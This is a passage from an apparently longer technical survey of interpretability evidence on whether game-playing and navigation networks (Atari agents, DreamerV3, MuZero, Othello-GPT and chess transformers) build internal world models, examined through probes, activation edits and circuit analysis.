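They found the same in all seven Atari games they studied. One Space Invaders machine had 102 decision points, and they could remove every one without lowering its score. A fixed sequence of joystick moves, played without looking at the screen, would have scored as well as the network. In three control tasks that involve chance, some decisions were necessary. A machine that balances a pole on a cart kept two decision points and switched from pushing left to pushing right according to the pole's velocity. A machine that lands a spacecraft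 kept 184 of its 195 decision points.

The experiments used versions of the Atari games without randomness, and the Pong player won each point with much the same shot. If a given frame always comes at the same moment of the same rally, the player can infer the ball's direction from either the frame alone or the number of steps since the rally began. This explains why the merged machine could work from the screen without memory, while the pruned machine could work from the sequence alone. Before merging, the machine had 373 states and 372 observations, so its table had about 139,000 possible entries, of which repetitive play can fill only a small part. An observation may therefore seem to lead to the same state regardless of memory only because the player has hardly ever met it with a different memory.

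These players react to the screen, so changing the screen could change their moves, but their reactions don't affect the score. Danesh and colleagues warn that people would naturally read a strategy into an attention map. In Atari games with randomness, the machines their method produced consisted mostly of states that never recurred from one episode to the next. Either the method breaks down in these games, or the networks store many fixed routines and follow whichever one fits best.

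### Maps in the memory of blind agents

A fixed sequence of moves doesn't help an agent in a building it has never entered. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind recurrent agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. At each step, the agent receives only the goal's position, its position relative to where it started, and its heading. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop.

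These agents reached the goal in 95 per cent of episodes in new houses and scored 62.9 out of 100 on a measure that rewards short paths. A simple rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46, even with an outside hint about whether to turn left or right at each wall. An agent trained in only one house, with fixed coordinates, memorised the routes and failed completely in new houses.

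To measure how far back the agents' memory reaches, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the hidden state at each step from only the last $k$ observations, starting from a zero state. With $k = 1$, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

The agents have no collision sensor, but a linear probe of the hidden state detected collisions with 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe of only ten of the 3,072 units reached 96 per cent. An agent can detect a collision by comparing its actual movement with the movement that would normally occur, which requires memory of the previous step.

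To test whether the agents use longer-term memory, Wijmans and colleagues had one agent find its way from a start to a target, then transplanted its final hidden state into a second agent. The transplant made the second agent far better at the same trip and at the trip back. The second agent skipped the detours the first had made around obstacles.

The transplant shows that the hidden state contains useful information about the house, but not necessarily a map. A record of the route with the dead ends removed would produce the same shortcuts, and Wijmans and colleagues found that the agents do forget their detours. The researchers could also decode the free floor space from the hidden state in surprising detail, which is better evidence for a map.

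Scores for decoded maps need a baseline. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) reports that, in a maze of 15 by 15 squares, giving the same answer every time predicts the walls with 78 per cent accuracy. All the study's models retained some information, but in this maze they barely beat a model without memory.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), of Harvard's Kempner Institute, studied memory over longer periods in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. They built ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares where a recurrent agent must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill. Agents without memory don't survive for long, and an agent that dies starts again in a new world.

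The agents first explored in loops from their starting point and later walked directly between patches they had found. A statistical model of their choices showed that they preferred patches they had visited recently and patches that had yielded more food. The patches were out of sight when the agents chose them, so the agents must have kept in memory some trace of how recently they had visited each patch and how much food it had yielded.

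Simmons-Edler and colleagues could also predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its hidden state, which they interpret as a sign of implicit planning. This seems to me weak evidence of planning. If an agent habitually walks in straight lines between patches, its future position is predictable whether or not the agent represents it. The training also explicitly required the agent to track its current position, so it is unsurprising that the hidden state encodes that position. Comparing these predictions with ones based on the agent's position, heading and recent path would show how much the hidden state adds. A stronger test would be to alter the supposed plan and see whether the agent goes somewhere else, as researchers have done with a network that plays Sokoban.

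### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and then practises inside that model. In the notation of *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024), its memory follows these rules:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, $a_{t-1}$ the last action and $x_t$ the current screen. The agent samples $z_t$ from a distribution that depends on $x_t$ and $h_t$. Another part of the model predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. During practice there are no real screens, so DreamerV3 continues from this prediction instead. An instruction that has disappeared from the screen can affect a later action only if these updates preserve it.

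Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, looked for the parts of the network that store such information and act on it. He reports that a subnetwork, or circuit, with as little as 0.16 per cent of the original parameters can retain full performance.

His extraction method is differentiable, which means that gradients guide the search. Deciding whether a weight belongs to a circuit is an all-or-nothing choice, and such choices block gradients, as the branches in the Atari emulator did. The usual solution is to multiply each weight $\theta_i$ by a mask $m_i$ that can take any value between 0 and 1. The weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise something like

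$$D(m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $D(m)$ measures how much worse the masked network does its job and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping a weight. Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit. A higher price produces a smaller circuit, until performance begins to suffer.

A circuit this small would make the memory much easier to study. In the terms Heimersheim and Nanda use for patching, however, retained performance shows only that the circuit is sufficient. The full network may not depend on it, since another 0.16 per cent might do just as well. Testing for that dependence would require deleting the circuit from the full network and checking whether the agent forgets.

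This check is more important because Sobotka also found that the circuits emerge early in training and that applying them as masks to undertrained networks can improve those networks. One explanation is that the circuit was already there and the mask removed interference from other weights. But if deleting the right weights can make a network better at a task, choosing which weights to delete is itself a kind of training. The search for a circuit might therefore create some of the ability it appears to reveal. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the ability comes from the search.

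Sobotka also used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour after training, with an average success rate of 90 per cent. This comes close to Gurushankar and Grover's standard for reverse engineering, but gradients can find an edit that works without anyone knowing what the edited weights represent. The researchers who redirected the maze-solving mouse tested the interpretation that certain channels mark where the cheese is. A successful gradient edit doesn't test an interpretation like this, though it is evidence that the circuit is a good place to control the agent, especially if editing the same number of randomly chosen weights works less well.

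### What MuZero's model predicts

Part of DreamerV3's training is to reconstruct the screen, which *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes as a balance between preserving what the agent sees and keeping its internal states predictable. MuZero, an earlier system that plays board games and Atari, has no such requirement. It consists of three networks:

$$s_t = h(o_t), \qquad (r_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = g(s_t, a_t), \qquad (p_t, v_t) = f(s_t)$$

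MuZero's network $h$ turns the observation into an internal state $s_t$, and $g$ predicts the reward and the next internal state for a given action. From any internal state, $f$ estimates which moves are promising and how well the game will go. MuZero chooses a move by building a tree of possible futures, applying $g$ once for each move in the tree. It is trained only to predict rewards, good moves and outcomes, so $s_t$ doesn't have to contain the board.

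MuZero suits the test of updating because $g$ has exactly the same form as the program's rule $T$. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder that draws the observation from the internal state. They trained versions for 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. They let $g$ run for up to 20 steps and compared the decoded pictures with the actual observations.

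In the board games, the pictures stayed close to the real positions for several steps and became blurry by the twentieth. Even when the model ran from the opening move with no further input from the board, the predicted games broadly followed the real ones. The Atari predictions were worse. They matched the real games for five steps, the number MuZero is trained to predict, and then diverged. Scores and small moving objects, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, became blurry.

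Guei and colleagues attribute the difference to the visual complexity of Atari. That is plausible, but the games also differ in how much the player has to predict. A move in Gomoku adds one stone and changes nothing else on the board. Go is harder because a move can also capture stones, so the rule for updating the board depends on whether there is a capture. Errors averaged over 500 games don't show whether MuZero handles captures correctly.

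In Breakout, the decoder couldn't draw the ball even for the current frame, before any prediction. This doesn't show that MuZero had lost track of the ball, since this version averaged 359 points. A two-pixel ball takes up about 0.02 per cent of the 96-by-96 picture, so leaving it out barely increases the decoder's error. A probe for the ball's coordinates would be a fairer test. The decoder may also overstate what an ordinary MuZero keeps, because it trained together with the rest of the network, which pushes the internal state to contain a picture. However, the two versions played about equally well.

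*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) compares the states that $h$ computes from real observations with those that $g$ predicts for the same moments. The two sets lie in completely different regions of the state space because nothing in MuZero's training makes them match. A probe trained on one set could therefore fail on the other, even if both contained the ball's position.

MuZero plays very well despite its errors. Guei and colleagues conclude that the search corrects for many of them, although very large search trees still weaken its play. Their Atari players simulated only 18 steps per decision in training, spread over a branching tree, so the search probably rarely went far beyond the five steps the model predicts well.

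### When a network replaces the game program

A neural game engine has to replace the game program entirely, whereas MuZero's predictions only have to be good enough to choose a move. GameNGen, which researchers at Google presented in 2024, is a neural game engine for the shooting game Doom. It generates each new frame from recent frames and the player's actions.

Suppose the player shoots a monster, walks into another room and comes back later. Doom keeps the monster's death in memory, but the learned engine has only its recent frames. If the monster is no longer in those frames, the engine has to generate the first room without a record of what was there. The ammunition count is more likely to stay correct because it is always on screen, so the engine can copy it from one frame to the next. The game can therefore look right for long stretches even though the engine has lost much of its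 state.

Let $o$ stand for frames and $a$ for actions, and suppose the engine draws the next frame from

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{t-k}, \ldots, o_t,\; a_{t-k}, \ldots, a_t)$$

If two games differ only in whether the player killed the monster, and their last $k+1$ frames and actions are identical, the formula gives the same probabilities for both, but the real program gives different results. More training can't change that. The engine needs a longer window or a separate memory.

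A separate memory doesn't guarantee that a model retains the state. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022) describes a test in which learned models were given 15 real frames and then predicted the next 35, with the actions fixed in advance. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, has a recurrent memory but still distorted objects and changed their colours. A model with a gating mechanism designed to retain information preserved the objects' colours and locations better.

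Researchers have mostly probed learned simulators for state that is visible on the screen, which is an easier test than probing for hidden state. For example, Zhang could read the ball's horizontal position in Pong from both IRIS and DIAMOND, with $R^2$ values of 0.97 and 0.98. Zhang also notes that probes of single frames can miss what a network tracks over time. To test whether a simulator has lost hidden state, a researcher could use an emulator to prepare pairs of games with the same recent frames but different values in RAM, then try to predict the differing byte from the simulator's activations. If the simulator receives only those frames, no probe can do better than chance.

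## Does a network trained on move lists reconstruct the board?

An Atari player or a learned simulator receives much of the game state in the screen image, but a network that receives only a list of Othello moves must compute any representation of the board in its activations from those moves.

Othello starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Each move must trap and turn over at least one enemy disc, and a player with no such move passes. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins.

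### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre. Each word starts as a random vector, so nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours, or even that there is a board.

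The main version was trained only to predict the next move in 20 million games in which a program chose every move at random from the legal ones. Random moves can't be predicted exactly, so the best the network can do is spread its probability over the legal moves and give none to the others. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. A version trained on about 110,000 games between expert players had a higher error rate of 5.17 per cent.

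They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The nonlinear probes were small networks with one hidden layer. These are the lowest error rates across the eight layers:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network does represent the board, but in a nonlinear form.

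They tested use by editing the activations. For a given game they chose one square and changed its disc, say from white to black, which changes the set of legal moves. They then adjusted the activations $x$ at the last move in the list, in small steps, until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board:

$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between the probe's output and the altered board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They made the edit at the fourth layer and repeated it at every later one.

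If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, the score compares them with the network's top $N$ choices and counts both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Measured against the altered boards, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. Each illegal move in the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means about six illegal moves per hundred boards. On a second set of 1,000 boards, which no legal game could reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because the network can't have learned the legal moves for those boards from any game in its training.

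The same edits also show which squares a prediction depends on. In the network trained on random games, changing a disc affected the prediction almost only when that disc helped make the predicted move legal. In the network trained on expert games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because a strong player's move depends on much more than legality. This method alters the state of the game, whereas saliency maps of Atari screens are made by blurring pixels.

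### Mine and theirs

Nanda's blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that some of the network's neurons were active on every other move. One of them seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. This suggested that the network represents a disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This scheme suits the task, since the network predicts moves for both players. Swapping the colour of every disc would turn Black's legal moves into White's, so one set of rules in terms of "mine" and "theirs" covers both.

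The two opening moves from the first section, Black d3 and White c3, turn the disc on d4 black and then white again. "Mine" here means belonging to the player about to move.

| After the move | Next to move | Disc on d3 | Disc on d4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black d3 | White | Black, theirs | Black, theirs |
| White c3 | Black | Black, mine | White, theirs |

The disc on d3 stays black throughout, but its relative label changes from "theirs" to "mine" because the turn has passed to Black. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine the label with the turn. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc is mine and $-1$ if it is theirs, and let $p$ be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc is black when the two agree and white when they differ:

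| $m$ | $p$ | $m \times p$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Black (d3 after the first move) |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Black (d3 after the second move) |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | White |

A linear probe given only $m$ and $p$ computes $w_1 m + w_2 p + c$, which should be positive for black and negative for white. Adding the results for the two black rows gives $2c$, so $c$ would have to be positive. The two white rows also add up to $2c$, so $c$ would have to be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

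A nonlinear probe, however, can compute $m \times p$ with two hidden units, because $|m + p| - 1$ has the same value in all four rows. Nanda suspects that the earlier nonlinear probe had learned something like this. If so, the network's representation was linear and the probe added the nonlinear step. A simple way to check is to hold the turn fixed. When Black is always to move, $p$ is always $+1$ and the colour is $m$. A linear probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, was almost perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other moves once its output was reversed. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Othello-GPT's creators, had expected a truly nonlinear representation.

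Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then tested the idea systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The best linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75 per cent with "black", "white" and "empty". They also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's.

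Nanda and colleagues also simplified the edits. They added the probe's direction for the desired label to the residual stream at each layer, instead of searching for suitable activations step by step. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, which was about as good as the earlier method's result. When they erased a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

### How much of the work does the probe do?

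A sceptic could object that the probe computes the board, rather than the network. A powerful enough probe could replay the game from a stored list of moves, and the nonlinear probe probably did compute the product of two variables itself.

A linear probe is too simple to replay a game, but parts of an Othello board can be worked out without replaying it. Apart from the four centre squares, a square is empty if nobody has played on it. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy after only the attention part of the first layer. A disc is also often the colour of the player who placed it. So a probe could score well without any information about flips, which are the hard part of tracking the board.

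The edits answer much of the objection. If a probe had assembled the board from traces the network doesn't use to choose moves, pushing the activations along the probe's directions would be unlikely to produce the legal moves of the altered board. Nanda was wary of the original edits because a search by gradient descent can push activations far from anything seen in normal operation. Adding one vector per layer is less likely to do this. But we can't tell from a successful edit how much of a probe's accuracy comes from flips and how much from the move list itself.

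*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) compares each probe's accuracy with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy that a separate predictor can reach from simple facts about the moves, and the ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. For the richest of the three floors, the predictor uses the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped.

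| Source of the prediction | Black, white, empty | Mine, theirs, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Floor: move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Floor: also the most recent moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Floor: also who played on the square, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Othello-GPT, linear probe | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Othello-GPT, nonlinear probe | 0.892 | 0.985 |

The share of the gap that a probe closes is

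$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

With the richest floor, the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 0.92 of the gap. The linear probe for black and white scores −0.30, because it does worse than a predictor that ignores flips. Garg also gave a linear probe both the flip-free board and the network's activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.99 for "mine" and "theirs", but made almost no difference for black and white (−0.001). The activations therefore contain the effects of the flips, in a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum.

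Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a learned model, given in the first section, requires that no equally simple function can compute the same answer directly from the observation. The floor makes this requirement measurable, and the relative encoding easily meets it.

Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white closes only 45 per cent of the gap, but this is weak evidence against the original experiment, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions and treats the scores as lower bounds. The original nonlinear probe was 98.3 per cent accurate, which would close about nine tenths of the same gap. The floor does rule out any conclusion from the old linear score, since knowing who placed each disc is enough to explain it.

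A predictor that used rough rules about flips, for example that discs in the corners never turn over, might set a higher baseline, but Garg didn't test one. The probe's 99 per cent could therefore reflect good approximations as well as exact flips. Garg's check of the network suggests that approximation could matter after a pass. The network's top choice was legal in 99.94 per cent of positions, but only in 98.67 per cent of those that followed a pass. The list doesn't mark passes, so after one the network can no longer work out whose turn it is by counting moves.

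In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the board layout. The models also learned very similar board features.

### Squares and colours as separate parts

A linear probe treats the board as 192 unrelated yes-or-no questions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. A game program would more likely store an array, in which each square has an address and any address can hold the same few values. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, May 2026) tested whether Othello-GPT's board can be described in a similar way.

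Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for every square and a vector $f_c$ for every label. (They call the labels colours, although they are relative to the current player.) A table $B$ holds the whole board as a sum of products, one for each square $s$ with its label $c(s)$:

$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{c(s)}^{\top}, \qquad \text{score}(s, c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

Take only d3 and d4 after the two opening moves, when d3 is mine and d4 is theirs. Let the square vectors be $(1, 0)$ for d3 and $(0, 1)$ for d4, and the label vectors $(1, 1)$ for mine, $(1, -1)$ for theirs and $(-1, 0)$ for empty. (These numbers are invented.) Then

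$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by the vector for d4 picks out the second row, $(1, -1)$. Comparing that row with the three label vectors gives 0 for "mine", 2 for "theirs" and −1 for "empty", so the answer is "theirs". Changing the disc on d4 means replacing one product in the sum, using the same label vectors as for any other square.

In the real probe, a linear map computes $B$ from the network's activations. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, the probe reached 99 per cent accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to about the same size with a general-purpose method gave only 85 per cent accuracy, so the saving seems to come from the division into squares and labels. One axis of the label vectors separates empty squares from occupied squares, and the other separates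 "mine" from "theirs".

The square vectors also reflect the geometry of the board, although the network received squares only as arbitrary words. About 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board. The distances between rows and between columns explain 54 per cent of the variation in similarity between the vectors. Some of this comes from the game and the design of the probe. The distances still explained 24 per cent when Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards.

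Edits made with this probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The error counts are somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues tried different edit strengths for each test position. They also say they don't claim that the network itself computes such products or stores squares and colours separately. With 64 numbers per square, the probe is just another way of writing the ordinary linear probes. The experiment shows that the 192 directions share a structure, but the network may not use that structure anywhere.

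### Chess from records of real games

Most of the Othello evidence comes from networks trained on random games, and the version trained on expert games gave weaker results. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the expert-game version was trained on too few games. He trained two transformers, one with 8 layers and one with 16, on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. They receive the usual game notation one character at a time, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". This notation often omits a piece's starting square. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3, and the reader needs the position to work out which knight.

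The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, every game had a move sequence not found in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not simply repeating memorized games.

Each square can now be in 13 states, either empty or holding one of six kinds of piece in two colours. Karvonen adopted the relative encoding and trained one set of linear probes for White's moves and another for Black's. The best probes on the larger network classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, making about one mistake in every four boards. The same probes on an untrained network reached 75 per cent, presumably mainly because at least half the squares are always empty and many pieces spend much of the game where they started. A baseline like Garg's, which tracked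 each square's usual occupant, would be a tougher comparison.

For the edits, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. The input still contained the original moves. He then sampled five moves from the edited network in each of 5,000 positions. Here are the shares of legal moves for the larger network:

| | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
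|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 40.5 to 92 per cent is less conclusive than it looks, because removing a piece leaves most other moves legal, and an edit that only discouraged the network from moving that piece would also score well. The first column has better evidence. After the edit, the share of the network's moves that were legal was 6.6 percentage points higher on the altered board than on the original. At least that share of moves must have been legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving to the square the piece had occupied, so the network treated the square as vacant when it made them. The edits also had side effects, since removing one pawn made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

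The chess network also represents the players' skill, which helps it predict moves because weak and strong players make different moves in the same position. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent in an untrained network. Karvonen then took the difference between the average activations for strong and weak players and added it to the network's activations. In games that started with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's win rate against Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. No chess program keeps player skill as part of the game state, so an account of this network that covered only the position would fail the completeness test.

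### One position, two routes

Chess players can reach the same position through different move orders. For example, White can bring out the king's knight and then the queen's knight, or the reverse, and the position will be the same. A program that stores only the position does not record the order, but a network that receives the moves could represent the two games differently.

In the preprint *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested this on a 12-layer chess transformer. From 200,000 move sequences, they selected the piece arrangements that at least ten sequences reached. They then measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) between the network's activations for different move sequences that reached the same arrangement, and subtracted the average similarity between activations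 in general.

| Layer | Extra similarity for the same arrangement | Accuracy of the linear board probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

All the differences were statistically significant, and Davis and colleagues conclude that the network's representation depends on the position and not on the path.

Activations from different games that reach the same position are much more alike than chance, but the test doesn't show that they are the same, so it is safer to say that they depend mostly on the position. The test is also easy to pass, because positions that ten different games reach are probably mostly from the opening, where the games contain much the same moves in a different order. Two activations picked at random, by contrast, may come from very different stages of very different games. A harder test would compare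 games that share nearly all their moves but end in different positions. The similarity also keeps rising in layers after the one where the board probe is most accurate. In the last layers, some of it may come from the output, since the same position leads to similar predictions for the next move.

A network's representation of a position should depend partly on the moves that led to it. If a king moves and later returns, the pieces may stand exactly as before, but the king can no longer castle. Grouping games by the arrangement of the pieces ignores this part of the state, which a network must track to play by the rules.

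The edits in this study are more direct evidence that the network represents the board. After White's e-pawn and Black's d-pawn had each advanced two squares, the network gave 75.8 per cent of its probability to capturing the black pawn. Davis and colleagues then used the probe's directions to put Black's d-pawn back on its starting square and advance Black's e-pawn instead, which blocks White's e-pawn. After the edit, the network gave almost no probability to moving White's e-pawn and 76 per cent to moving White's d-pawn. This is a single example, but it tests moving pieces to new squares, which deleting one piece does not.

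Edits that used linear probes to remove a piece succeeded 88 per cent of the time across many positions, judged by the probability the network gave to legal moves. Edits that used sparse autoencoders succeeded 41 per cent of the time. The linear probes read the board best at layers 7 and 8, but the edits worked best in earlier layers. So the layer where a variable is easiest to decode may be the wrong place to change it, perhaps because the network has already used the variable by that point.

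A game program overwrites the old board with the new one at each move, so it doesn't need to store the earlier moves. Othello-GPT contains something that resembles a step in this process. Nanda and colleagues could read from its activations which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of up to 0.97. Subtracting the "flipped" direction at one of these discs reduced the errors, measured against the altered board, from 1.69 to 0.49. But the network can't compute its board by applying the flips one move at a time. Each update would need the finished board from the previous move and take at least one layer, so the network's eight layers allow at most eight updates in a row, while a game can have 60 moves.

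Edits to the network's internal board also suggest a different process. In one example, Li and colleagues changed one disc at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. They had to repeat the edit at later layers before it held. If the network had been working forward from a stored board, the false disc should have stayed. The correction must have come from elsewhere in the activations, most likely from the moves, which the edit had left untouched.

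## Does the network follow the game's rules or a set of special cases?

A program that plays Othello needs a correct board, a rule for turning discs over after a move, and a rule for finding the next player's legal moves. Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it, but they don't show how the network updates the board after a move or how it finds the legal moves from the board.

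The program's rule for legality starts at an empty square $s$ and looks along each of the eight directions $d$ (rows, columns and diagonals). The move is legal if, in at least one direction and for some number $k \geq 1$,

$$s+d,\ \ldots,\ s+kd \ \text{ are theirs} \quad \text{and} \quad s+(k+1)d \ \text{ is mine}$$

After the player moves, the program flips those $k$ discs in every direction that meets the condition. The same few instructions handle every square, direction and length.

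### One rule or 960 cases

A programmer could get the same legal moves from a list of 960 entries. Each entry would give a square, a direction and a number of enemy discs, for example "a1 is empty, b1 is theirs and c1 is mine". The list leaves out the four centre squares, which are never empty.

A single neuron can handle one entry. Let each bracket equal 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

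$$n = \max(0,\ [\text{a1 empty}] + [\text{b1 theirs}] + [\text{c1 mine}] - 2)$$

The neuron outputs 1 when all three statements are true and 0 otherwise, and its output can raise the score for a1. Each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 MLP neurons, so the whole list would fit in one layer.

A transformer has few alternatives to special cases. It reuses its weights at every place in the move list, but it represents the squares of the board as different directions within one vector, so it has no built-in way to run one line-checking routine on all of them. A convolutional network that took the board as input would apply the same filter at every square. A complete and correct list of special cases gives exactly the same moves as the program's loop, so relying on one is a problem only if entries are missing or wrong.

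A list with many missing entries can still score very well, because the usual test checks only whether the network's top choice is legal. Only 304 of the 960 entries concern a single enemy disc, but a network that had learned just those could choose a legal move in any position where at least one move traps a single disc in some direction. The test can also miss gaps in what the network has learned. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, and the network gives nine of them a probability of 11 per cent each and the tenth only 1 per cent. The network passes, even though it almost rules out a legal move.

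Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, use a score that would notice:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)}$$

Here $P$ is the correct distribution over moves, $Q$ is the network's, $U$ gives every move the same probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first. A perfect network scores 1 and a random guesser scores 0. The network in the example scores 0.92. Chawla and colleagues' network for ordinary Othello averages 0.995, so it can make an omission that large in at most about one position in 15.

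### Neurons that check for a pattern

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched the network for neurons that behave like entries in such a list. They used data from 6,000 games to fit a decision tree to each MLP neuron. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, in this case the neuron's activation. The questions could cover the label of any square ("mine", "theirs" or "empty"), the latest move, and which discs that move flipped. Each path through a tree had at most four questions.

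In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons respond when a particular diagonal makes a particular square legal. The limit of four questions probably affects the count. A line with $k$ enemy discs involves $k+2$ squares, so a tree can fully check lines with one or two enemy discs, but not longer lines. Some of the other 1,135 neurons may follow rules that are too long for these trees, and others may not follow rules of this kind.

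Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, its performance dropped sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

In a more precise test, Singh and colleagues picked two three-square patterns for each square that would make it a legal move, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They set to zero the neurons whose trees respond to one of these patterns, then compared positions in which only that pattern was present with positions in which only the other was. The table gives averages for the 48 squares outside the middle four-by-four block.

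| After the ablation | Targeted pattern present | Other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Move keeps less than 10% of its probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Move keeps less than 1% of its probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |
| No illegal move ranks among the network's top $N$, where $N$ is the number of legal moves | 99.8% | 99.9% |

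The headline claim of a five- to tenfold difference comes from the middle two rows, and the average fall in probability differs only by a factor of two. Still, the damage is selective, whereas breaking the line-checking loop in a conventional program would affect every line on the board. The network seems to store at least part of the rule separately for each pattern. In about two thirds of the targeted cases, however, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms they have not found.

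Neurons also help to update the board, and their conditions can differ from the program's. Singh and colleagues describe a second-layer neuron, found by Lin and colleagues in 2024, that fires when the latest move was a4 and both b4 and c4 are occupied. It pushes b4, c4 and d4 towards "theirs", meaning the player who has just moved. If Black played a4 to capture discs in the a-column while b4 and c4 were white and d4 was empty, the program would flip no discs in the fourth row. The neuron, if this description is complete, would mark all three squares as Black's, including the empty d4. Since probes read the final board with over 99 per cent accuracy, other parts of the network must usually correct such mistakes.

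### Two routes to one board

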